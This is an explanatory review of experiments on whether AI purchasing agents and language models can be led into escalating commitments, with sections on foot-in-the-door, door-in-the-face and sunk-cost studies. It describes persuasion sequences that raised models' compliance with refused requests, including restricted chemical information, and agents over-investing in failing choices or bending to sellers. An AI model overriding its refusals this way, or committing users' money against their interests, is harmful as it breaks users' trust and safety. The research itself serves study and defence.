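# Can AI agents acting for users be led into escalating commitments? Experiments and contract-law safeguards

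## What an escalating commitment is and why an agent might make one

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a person. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It can search, fill in forms, write to companies and, in some products, pay. By the end of 2026, agents are ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, for Pro subscribers in September, and *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported their arrival on the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. A dot can act before its user asks. In examples from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or notices that a recently bought television now sells for $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves.

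*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that payment goes through ChatGPT Wallet, which US Plus subscribers also received in December. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the agent had permission to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card number, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. For now a person reviews every payment, but OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

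Suppose a user's agent looks for cheaper broadband. The seller offers a free month, then a discount in return for a twelve-month contract, then a television bundle on top. This is an escalating commitment if each agreement is larger than the last and the earlier ones make the later ones more likely. If the agent would have accepted the bundle on the first day, the sequence doesn't qualify, because the earlier agreements didn't lead to the purchase. Requiring the user to approve each payment gives some protection, but the user sees one total at a time, and a free month may involve no payment to approve.

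In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. The agent owes the principal duties, such as loyalty, and the principal can sue if the agent breaks them. An AI agent is not a legal person, owes no duties, and has no money to pay damages. The user is still in roughly the position of a principal and may have to pay, depending on the rules about authority, which is the power to bind another person.

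### Foot-in-the-door, sunk cost and anchoring

The foot-in-the-door technique is to make a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed, as when a charity collector asks a householder to sign a petition and comes back a week later for a donation. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the two experiments that made the technique famous. In one, a caller asked Californian women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product. Only 22 percent of the women who heard just that request agreed, compared with 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before. The rate was 33 percent among women who had agreed to answer the questions but were not asked them, and 28 percent among those who had received only a friendly introductory call, so acquaintance with the caller explains little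 of the rise.

In the other experiment, researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Among residents nobody had approached before, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Among those who had first signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, a different task on a different topic, 47 percent agreed. A different person made the second request, so the residents were not just being loyal to someone they had already helped.

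Later research found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of all those asked say yes, that is a gap of about 17 percentage points, compared with 31 and 59 in the original experiments. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine for *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it worked in neither country.

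The kind of request also seems to matter, and the evidence that the technique works on people in sales is weaker than its reputation suggests. Dillard and his co-authors concluded that the request must be prosocial, meaning that it helps other people. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 effects from experiments in which people first did something good. A first good act reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was a little under half a standard deviation. They left out studies with commercial requests, such as market research, so their result is not evidence for or against the technique in sales. They do cite several earlier reviews that found the effect across foot-in-the-door studies in general.

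Sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives the example of two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. The friend who paid $12 for his ticket wants to go, although the money is gone either way, while the friend who won his ticket wants to stay home. Arkes and Blumer also asked 61 students to imagine holding non-refundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one costing $100 and the other costing $50 but expected to be more enjoyable. Of the 61, 33 chose the $100 trip.

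Arkes and Blumer found the same pattern with real money. They arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first half of the season, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, and the discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. Forty years later, Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, put a version of the blizzard question to an online sample of Americans and again found that people who had paid were more willing to go out in the snow. But most people in the same study would not play tennis through an injury to get their money's worth from a $300 membership fee.

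*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates choices about what to use, such as which ticket, from "progress decisions" about whether to keep paying for something unfinished, such as the Concorde airliner. A purchasing agent halfway through a series of payments faces a progress decision. When people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it, researchers call this escalation of commitment. Staw studied it in a 1976 investment experiment with business students.

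Anchoring is the influence of a first number, or a first piece of evidence, on a later judgement. Someone who sees a second-hand bicycle listed at $600 tends to offer more than someone who sees the same bicycle listed at $400. Part of that difference may be sensible, since an asking price can carry information about quality. Laboratory tests therefore use uninformative numbers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how common a disease is, preceded by an irrelevant prompt asking whether the figure is more or less than 80 percent, where the high number raises the estimate.

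### When it makes sense to continue

The rational test for going on with something half finished is short: continue only if the expected future benefit exceeds the remaining cost.

Suppose an agent has enrolled its user in an online bookkeeping course and paid $180 for the first two of three modules. The third costs $90, and the user gets a certificate only after finishing all three. The certificate would be worth $400 if a particular employer accepted it, but the employer has just changed its rules, and the chance that it will accept the certificate is now 20 percent. The expected benefit of finishing is therefore 0.2 × $400 = $80, which is less than the $90 cost, so the agent should stop.

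In symbols, let *S* be the money already spent, *C* the remaining cost, *V* the value of success and *p* its probability. Stopping leaves the user with −*S*. Continuing leaves *pV* − *C* − *S* on average. Since *S* stands on both sides it cancels, and the condition for continuing is *pV* > *C*. Changing the amount already spent changes how bad the whole affair looks and nothing else:

| Already spent | Result if the agent stops | Expected result if it continues | Difference |
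|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$20 | −$30 | −$10 |
| $180 | −$180 | −$190 | −$10 |
| $1,800 | −$1,800 | −$1,810 | −$10 |

Under the same rule, a buyer should finish some bad purchases. If the last module cost $50, the user would lose $150 on average by finishing and $180 by quitting. An agent that quit to avoid spending more on a bad purchase would cost its user an average of $30.

An agent can pass the test at every step and still get a bad deal. Suppose a seller charges $300 for a course that is certain to lead to a certificate worth $400, and reveals only after payment that there is a compulsory exam for $250. Paying for the exam passes the test, because $400 is more than $250, but the user ends up paying $550 for something worth $400. The agent has no bias in this example, and its mistake was agreeing to the first step without finding out the price of the last.

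Some facts about the past do belong in the calculation because they change what happens next. A deposit that the seller will return on cancellation is not sunk. With the $50 module, finishing was worth $30, but if cancelling now would bring back $60, the agent should cancel. A cancellation fee has the opposite effect. With the $90 module, finishing loses $10, but if cancelling costs $25, finishing loses less. With *R* for the refund and *F* for the fee, the condition for finishing becomes *pV* − *C* > *R* − *F*. Damage to reputation is harder to quantify but works like a fee, since sellers may start asking for money up front from a buyer who keeps backing out of deals. Earlier steps can also provide evidence about later ones. If the first two modules were well taught, the third is more likely to be good.

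An agent that sticks with its supplier may therefore be reasoning well. To show bias, an experimenter has to keep the agent's future prospects the same and vary only its past. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they were an airline president deciding whether to spend $1 million on a radar-proof plane when a rival already sold a better one. When $9 million of a $10 million budget had already been spent, 41 of 48 said yes. When nothing had been spent, 10 of 60 did. The students may have assumed that a plane costing $1 million in total would be worse than one costing $10 million, so Arkes and Blumer asked again with the new project priced at $10 million, and 10 of 60 again said yes.

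### Why a language model might stay consistent with itself

Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk-cost effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. We cannot assume that a program has such a wish, so if AI agents show the effect, the cause may be different.

One possible reason an agent escalates is the way it runs. Before each step, the model reads its history, which contains the user's instruction, the messages to and from the seller, and the actions so far with their results. (Some systems cut a long history down to a summary.) The model then writes the next action, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the history. The conjecture is that a run of acceptances in the history makes another acceptance more likely than the offer itself justifies. This is a reasonable guess because a language model learns to write what fits the text before it, and another acceptance fits after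 several. But a history full of broken promises and failed steps fits just as well with walking away from the deal.

Huang and colleagues suggest another possible source, which is that models may pick up reasoning shortcuts from the human writing they learn from, along with the language. They tested three models from 2024, well behind those that run purchasing agents now, on paired questions with and without a trigger for bias. On a set of judgement problems that included anchoring and sunk cost, the trigger moved the average answer by between 2.7 and 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. They could also detect the biases in the models' internal activity and reduce them by altering that activity. So the biases are real features of those models, but the experiment doesn't show that they came from human text. That text also contains many economics lessons on ignoring sunk costs. Such lessons seem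 to do little for people, as Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses showed the sunk cost effect as strongly as other students. Whether the lessons do more for a model is an open question.

An agent might also escalate because it was trained to be agreeable. After a model has learned from text, its developers usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to this stage, and other work in which training models to follow instructions strengthened some biases. Extending these findings to purchasing is conjecture, because the sycophancy they describe is towards the user, whereas in a sale the agent is asked to agree by the counterparty, whose interests may conflict with the user's. A model eager to please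 its user might even bargain harder.

Experiments can distinguish between these explanations to some extent. If the history is responsible, a fresh copy of the model that sees only the current offer and its true remaining costs should decide differently from one that has read the whole conversation. If agreeableness is responsible, the effect should be stronger in a model that developers have tuned to please than in the earlier version that has only learned from text. If the model is imitating people, money already spent should influence it strongly and a small first favour only weakly, as they do in humans.

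## A small request before a larger one, and a large request before a smaller one

Granting a small favour makes people modestly more likely to grant a second one. The effect on a language model was much larger in experiments at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with two requests it usually refuses, the more innocent of which was to insult the user. The model called the user a jerk in 19 percent of 1,000 conversations when simply asked to, and in all 1,000 when it had already given a milder insult.

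The experiment tested all seven principles of persuasion on a well-known list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. It used a foot-in-the-door sequence to test commitment, the idea that people try to act in line with what they have already agreed to. The other principles were authority, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (other people do it) and unity (we belong to the same group). Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33 percent of the time without a persuasive element and 72 percent with one.

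Each persuasive prompt had a matched control, a message of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. To test flattery, for example, the researchers praised the model in one version and humanity in the other. Without these controls, a rise in compliance might be due only to the extra words around the request. Those words had a large effect, since the controls alone produced the insult in 2 to 90 percent of conversations, depending on which principle they were matched to.

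That spread supports the authors' warning against ranking the principles by strength. Social proof added only 5 points to the rate of insults, but its control rate was already 90 percent, so it could not have added more than 10. The researchers also adjusted the prompts for each principle separately, to keep the rates away from 0 and 100 percent. A different flattering sentence might have ranked flattery higher.

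Of the seven controls, the one for commitment is the least well matched to its persuasive version. It consisted of the request alone, whereas the persuasive version also had an earlier request and reply. Some of the rise could therefore come from having any earlier conversation. Some could also come from the model reasonably inferring that a user who has just asked for a mild insult is probably joking. The two requests are also so alike that the model may just be repeating a pattern with one word changed. Repetition is a less likely explanation in Freedman and Fraser's experiments on householders, where days passed between the requests or a different person made the second.

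### Three newer models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a larger test on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. All 126,000 conversations contained a request for restricted chemical information. Because newer models often answer only in part, the researchers classified replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Another model sorted the replies, and two people checked a sample. Full or partial compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent overall, and from 47 to 83 percent for commitment. That 36-point rise is about twice the gap that Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's review implies for people under the best conditions.

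*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) breaks the commitment result down by model. Compliance rose from 26.2 to 86.1 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7 to 65.8 percent on GPT-5 mini, but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the pooled starting rate of 47 percent implies that Haiku was already complying about 82 percent of the time. It could not have risen by more than 18 points, so its smaller increase doesn't make it the most resistant of the three.

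Jordan also describes the earlier agreement as scripted, meaning that the experimenters wrote the compliant reply into the conversation. If so, an earlier agreement in the model's history is enough to produce the effect, even if the model didn't choose it.

Models seem to be growing more resistant. When Meincke and colleagues tried their original prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, compliance rose only from 23 to 33 percent, even after they excluded cases where the model always or never complied. Two of the researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models tend to do the opposite of what a tactic is meant to achieve when they detect it, so the researchers had to make their prompts subtler. Meincke nevertheless told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away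 completely. If the same holds in sales, an agent might resist an obvious hard sell but still agree to a series of small steps, none of which looks like a tactic.

### Consistency when nobody is persuading

A model's earlier answer can influence its later ones even if nobody is trying to exploit the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, in most cases after telling it what another model had supposedly answered. The model changed its mind 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when that answer was hidden. This is close to comparing a model that can see its whole history with a fresh copy that can't, and it suggests that seeing its earlier choices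 makes a model more likely to stick to them.

But the same experiments also found that the models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A seller who argues back might therefore talk an agent out of a sound refusal as easily as out of a bad purchase.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied 22 publicly downloadable models. He fixed a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, as yes or no, and measured how much this shifted its answer to another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In each model, the shift depended mostly on a single pattern of internal activity, and removing it left at most 17 percent of the effect.

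The direction of the shift was much less stable. A first yes shifted some later answers towards yes and others towards no, and the balance depended on the model's size and training. In one small model, Armstrong reversed the internal response by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. He also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A nudge towards yes had the opposite effect on 0 to 21 percent of questions before tuning and on 14 to 49 percent after it. Training a model to be helpful therefore did not make one yes follow another more reliably, which is mild evidence against agreeableness as the main cause.

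### Starting with a request that is too large

A seller can also start with the larger request. In the door-in-the-face technique, the seller might propose a three-year contract, expecting a refusal, and then offer the one-year contract it wanted all along. The requests shrink, so this is not an escalating commitment, but it can still test whether models stick to their earlier choices. If they do, a model that refused the first offer should also refuse the second.

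Making a large request before a smaller one has a modest effect on people. Jordan recounts the 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and others that introduced the technique, in which 50 percent agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7 percent of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a correlation of between 0.07 and 0.15. The technique works best when the requests serve a good cause, come from the same person, and follow each other without delay. An outrageous opening request can backfire. Researchers still disagree about why the technique works. People may feel they should return a concession, they may feel guilty about refusing, or the second request may look small beside the first.

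Jordan tried it on nine models in August 2026. Each of his 60 questions asked for one critical opinion about a type of organisation, for example which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. Each model received each question ten times under each of four conditions:

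- directly, with nothing before it;
- after the larger version of the same question;
- after a harmless factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer;
- after a large request on an unrelated subject.

Two models from other companies judged every reply, and Jordan counted it as compliance only if both said so. The percentages for the first three conditions were:

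| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

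The technique more than doubled compliance on Anthropic's Opus 5 and almost eliminated it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models started from similar rates, so their starting rates alone don't explain the difference. Compliance rose on four of the five Anthropic models but fell on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol. The small changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

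Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four trial runs, which guaranteed that its answer rate could rise. He then measured afresh how often it answered when asked directly, so the selection doesn't inflate the gain. However, the selected questions are near the limit of what Opus 5 will answer and may be further from the limits of other models.

A bigger complication with the Opus 5 figure is that both judges scored the reply to the larger request as a clean refusal in only 57.5 percent of cases. In many of the others, the model had already given some or all of the ranking, so the request for a single name added little. Opus 5 complied with the smaller request about 97 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 42.3 percent after a clean refusal. Some of the headline gain is therefore closer to foot-in-the-door than to door-in-the-face. But the questions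 that drew clean refusals were also harder, and when Jordan compared like with like, a gain of 33.7 points remained (27.0 if conversations, rather than questions, are weighted equally).

The technique combines a refusal with a concession to a smaller request, and the condition with an unrelated refusal separates their effects. Refusing something unrelated raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 16.8 and 10.7 points, and clearly lowered it on five other models. But on all nine models, compliance was higher after the larger version of the same question than after the unrelated request, though on two of them the difference could be due to chance. So coming down from a larger request seems to help with most models. The effect of having just refused something varies by model, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro it outweighed any benefit from the concession.

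Jordan suggests that a model keeps following the policy it set when it refused, and that the result depends on how much the refusal covered. A model that refuses to say that a ranking is objective has not ruled out giving an opinion. Similarly, an agent that turned down a three-year contract because it was too long could still accept a one-year contract, but an agent that refused because its user wants no contract at all would have to contradict itself to accept. Nobody has tested this on purchases, and Jordan inferred the explanation from the models' replies without examining their internal activity.

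The gain also disappeared when Jordan changed the kind of request. He took requests from public test collections that six of the models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or text to send. Starting with a larger version produced no clear gain on any model. Compliance on Opus 5 was 13.3 points lower, but with only 30 requests that drop could be chance. The content of a request mattered far more than what came before it. When Jordan had 265 of the requests for usable content rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of the new versions every time.

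### Why an earlier yes did not always help

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was too large to attribute to chance on seven of them, and compliance on the other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, was already close to zero. This counts against the simplest account of commitment in language models, in which any earlier cooperation makes a model more likely to agree to the next request. Here the models became less willing to give an opinion after cooperating on the same subject in the same conversation. The result also weakens one alternative explanation for the Wharton result, that any earlier exchange would have made the model more compliant.

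The result doesn't refute foot-in-the-door, because the harmless question was not a smaller version of the later request. A model has no reason to refuse to list an advertising agency's services, so answering isn't evidence that it would criticise one. The factual question may have set a neutral tone in which an opinion looked out of place, though this is a guess. A test of graded requests would start with a mild criticism and move on to a harsher one. Jordan didn't test this, or try a harmless question on an unrelated subject, which would show whether the change of task caused the drop. With the requests from public collections, a harmless first question made no difference or helped slightly, so the drop may be specific to these 60 questions.

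Three models appear in both the Wharton experiment and Jordan's. Haiku 4.5 followed its earlier reply in both, rising 15.9 points after an agreement to a smaller request and falling 16.0 points after a refused larger one. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash rose 33.1 and 59.9 points after an agreement to a smaller request but barely moved after a refused larger one. The experiments used different requests and scoring, so the sizes of these changes are not comparable, but a recorded yes seems to influence GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash more than a recorded no. If the same were true of purchases, a seller would gain more from a free trial than from an inflated opening offer.

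### From conversations to purchases

In both experiments the pressure came from the user. A purchasing agent would face pressure from the seller, whose messages it should treat as information about an offer, not as requests it has to satisfy. That could weaken the effect, or make no difference if the effect depends only on the history containing an agreement. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) directly audits sellers' influence on AI shoppers.

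In both cases, the model only produced text. Insulting a willing user or naming a complacent advertising agency doesn't involve ordering, signing or paying for anything. Developers also train models to refuse some of these requests, and the experiments measure how easily models can be led to comply anyway. Models have no comparable training to refuse broadband contracts. An agent deciding on one has to weigh the price against what its user needs, and a sequence of requests that overcomes a trained refusal may not affect that decision.

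This also changes what counts as a mistake. When a model is supposed to refuse, every additional yes is a failure, but in a sale some are good decisions, so a compliance rate alone can't show whether the agent chose badly. Suppose a free month makes an agent more likely to accept a television bundle at $30 a month. If the bundle is worth $20 a month to the user, accepting is a mistake. If it is worth $40, the free month has led the agent to a better decision, perhaps because it showed that the service works.

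Nobody's money was at stake either, and no earlier step had cost anything. This is partly an advantage for research, since it separates the effect of an earlier agreement from that of money already spent. A real sale often combines them, for instance when the first step is a paid deposit. The two effects might add up, or real money might make a model more careful.

The sequences were also short, with only one exchange before the request being measured. An escalating commitment can run to many steps, and neither experiment measured whether the effect grows, fades or levels off as steps are added. Jordan gave every model the same one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant and respond conversationally. A purchasing agent works under longer instructions about budgets and preferences, and Armstrong's reversal suggests that even a change in instructions could alter how a model responds to its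 own earlier answers.

An experiment on purchases could keep most of Jordan's design. The seller would offer the agent the same twelve-month contract under four conditions: with no prior exchange, after the agent accepts a free month, after a factual exchange, and after the agent turns down a three-year contract. The user's budget and the value of the service would be the same across conditions, and the seller would do all the persuading. Half of the contracts would be worth buying and half would not, so researchers could count bad purchases separately from good ones.

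## A failing investment and the pull of money already spent

In the experiments on small and large requests, the model lost nothing by agreeing. But an agent that buys things may already have spent its user's money, and changing course then means accepting a loss.

The standard test of how people handle such a loss comes from Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play a financial officer at a company with falling profits. Each student chose one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, to receive $10 million for research. Staw then gave them five years of results in which the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse, and the students divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only this last decision, after learning that a different officer had made the first. The original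 division received the most when the student had chosen it personally and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which students put in more money to avoid admitting that they had chosen wrongly.

Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports that 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the original procedure online with 400 people and found that they gave a division less money after bad results, whoever had made the first choice. But responsibility did increase spending after bad results. People who had made the first choice gave $8.41 million, compared with $6.99 million from those who hadn't.

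Responsibility also affects people playing for real money. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023), 51 people played a simplified poker game for a cash bonus. Before each new card, players could bet more points to stay in, or quit and keep the rest. They were more likely to stay in after bets they had made themselves than after bets the computer had made for them. Taken together, the paper's three experiments also linked a lack of responsibility to the opposite mistake, quitting too early. A model that spends little on a failing project may have good judgement, or it may just quit too easily.

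### One model deciding alone

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. This was one of four experiments, with 6,500 trials in all. The table shows how much of the $20 million went on average to the division that had received the first investment, with the results from Dhanda and colleagues for comparison:

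| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision-maker, good results | $11.49 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else, good results | $9.02 million | $14.19 million |
| Same decision-maker, bad results | $8.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Someone else, bad results | $6.99 million | $5.18 million |

The model responded to results much more strongly than people did. It also gave large sums to a recovering division, so its low spending on a failing one didn't come from a general tendency to abandon investments. In the 500 trials where the model itself had chosen the failing division, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

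After bad results, o4-mini gave $530,000 less to a division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, the opposite of the effect seen in people. The difference is under 3 percent of the budget, and the procedure may explain it. Staw had students write their names on the case materials to make them feel responsible, whereas Barkett and colleagues told the model that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. They gave this warning only when the model had made the first choice, and the warning alone could have made it more careful.

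The experiment is a better test of responsibility than of sunk cost, because every trial began with $10 million already invested. Without that investment, the model might have given the weaker division only $3 million, in which case the $4.65 million would include a sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer's question about the radar-proof plane had a version with no earlier spending. The model may also have recognised Staw's experiment and avoided the mistake it is famous for demonstrating, since the prompts kept his divisions and sums of money, and his paper has more than 3,000 citations.

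### An adviser, two peers and a worried executive

Next, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now had a plan for the $20 million. When the division was failing and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model endorsed the plan in 0 of 500 trials. This looks encouraging for anyone who wants a separate adviser to check an agent's purchases, but the model's other answers make it hard to interpret:

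| Results so far | Plan | Endorsed by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest in the same division | 0 percent |
| Bad | Switch to the other division | 12.6 percent |
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6 percent |
| Good | Switch to the other division | 85.8 percent |

Judged by the results alone, the adviser was usually wrong in three of these four situations. It rejected most proposals to leave a failing division and endorsed most proposals to leave a recovering one. A preference for splitting the money might explain why it rejected both plans after bad results, but not why it endorsed leaving a recovering division. The model may have tended not to endorse reinvestment of any kind, or the scoring may contain an error. In either case, the zero is weak evidence that the model can identify a bad reinvestment.

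In another experiment, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division they had chosen earlier. When the researchers described them as peers who would decide together, the agents escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2 percent). When one was a vice-president with sole power to decide and the other could only advise, the agents escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2 percent).

Barkett and colleagues don't define escalation here, and the meaning of the result depends on the definition. If escalation means giving the failing division more than half of the money, the model acting alone never escalated after its own bad choice, and discussion made its decisions much worse even when one agent was in charge. If it means giving that division any money, the model acting alone escalated in nearly every trial, and having one agent in charge improved its decisions.

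The published averages don't settle the question because they are inconsistent. They put consumer products' share of the money at 0.462 with one agent in charge, 0.992 between peers and 0.487 overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so if their averages were right, the overall average would be about 0.73. The two group figures also match the escalation rates digit for digit, so they may be a copying error.

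The experiment also lacked two useful controls: a lone agent scored by the same rule, and a division that was doing well. Peers who always stayed with their first choice, whatever the results, would also have escalated in nearly every trial. The difference between 46.2 and 99.2 percent is far too large to be chance, so telling the agents who was in charge changed their behaviour, but it is less clear that it changed how they dealt with failure. Barkett and colleagues describe this experiment inconsistently, listing it among those in which the model decided rationally but also calling its result perhaps the most concerning of all.

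In the last experiment, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one grew. The character's stock options depended on the declining division, and their job and reputation were at risk. The character was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Over 2,000 trials, the model put an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget into the declining division, and in 97.45 percent of trials it put in at least 60 percent of the budget.

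The stock options could make this a reasonable choice for the vice-president. Suppose they will be worth $400,000 if the division recovers and nothing otherwise, and that the investment raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 25 percent. The investment is then worth an expected $60,000 to the vice-president, even if the company would earn more by funding the other division. This conflict of interest would exist even if the company had never spent anything on the division. The researchers also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation and identity, so ignoring those concerns would have meant playing the role badly.

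Barkett and colleagues had no version without the personal stakes, so they compared the average allocation with an even split. An unbiased investor has no reason to split money evenly between a declining division and a growing one, so this comparison could understate the shift. It also can't separate the effect of twenty years' commitment from that of the options. A better experiment would tie the options to the growing division and leave the rest of the story unchanged. The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the answers cluster. About a quarter or more of the trials produced exactly 64.61 percent, and about a quarter exactly 83.60 percent.

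Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario is extreme and that they tested only one model, on hypothetical decisions. For a purchasing agent, the result is mainly a warning about conflicts of interest. If a developer tells an agent that its own record depends on a supplier's success, the agent has a reason to keep paying that supplier even when the user would be better off leaving.

### Hiding the name of the experiment

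A model may have read about the experiment used to test it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed a benchmark to address this. Each experiment has a "named" version, where the prompt names the effect under study, and a "blind" version, where the same task looks like routine work. The benchmark runs each version with the textbook scenario and with an invented one that has the same structure. Bose also tested each combination with no persona, an agreeable persona and a sceptical one, which makes twelve conditions.

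Bose tested whether a sentence about earlier investment made gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, more likely to continue a project. The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve conditions and changed the rate by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the sunk-cost effect in humans at about 35 points.

Naming the experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. In Solomon Asch's conformity study, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants went along with the group. On the textbook task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When Bose told it that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, it conformed in 83.3 percent of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment also increased the framing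 effect, in which a choice depends on whether its outcomes are presented as gains or losses. On the textbook scenario, this effect rose from 2 to 62 points.

A researcher who used only named versions would therefore find biases that the model doesn't show in routine work. Naming the test could also hide a bias, if the model identifies it as a sunk-cost test and deliberately ignores the money already spent. The blind conditions make this a less likely explanation for Bose's zero, although the model could have identified the test without being given its name.

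The invented scenarios test whether a model is repeating a result it has memorised. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, conformed in 46.2 percent of trials when Bose gave it an agreeable persona and named the textbook experiment. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, it conformed in 3.8 percent. In the sunk-cost tests, gpt-oss-120B ignored the earlier spending in both the textbook and the invented scenarios, so it probably wasn't just repeating a memorised answer.

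Unlike Barkett and colleagues' experiment, Bose's compares prompts that mention earlier spending with prompts that don't. However, the test was easy because every scenario stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that acts on these statements will stop whether or not money has already been spent, so a weak sunk-cost effect would not show up.

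A close decision would be a better test. In the earlier bookkeeping course example, finishing the last module had an expected benefit of $80. If the module also cost $80, finishing and stopping would be equally good, so even a slight pull from the $180 already spent could determine the choice.

Bose tested sunk cost on only one model, gpt-oss-120B, with one textbook scenario and one invented one. The result is probably not specific to that model, because Pagliaro found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models in a 2026 study that Bose cites.

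The agreeable persona didn't produce a sunk-cost effect either, although it made gpt-oss-120B more likely to conform. This is some evidence that agreeableness alone doesn't make a model continue a failing project, but it is limited because a one-sentence instruction to be warm and cooperative differs from training a model on people's ratings.

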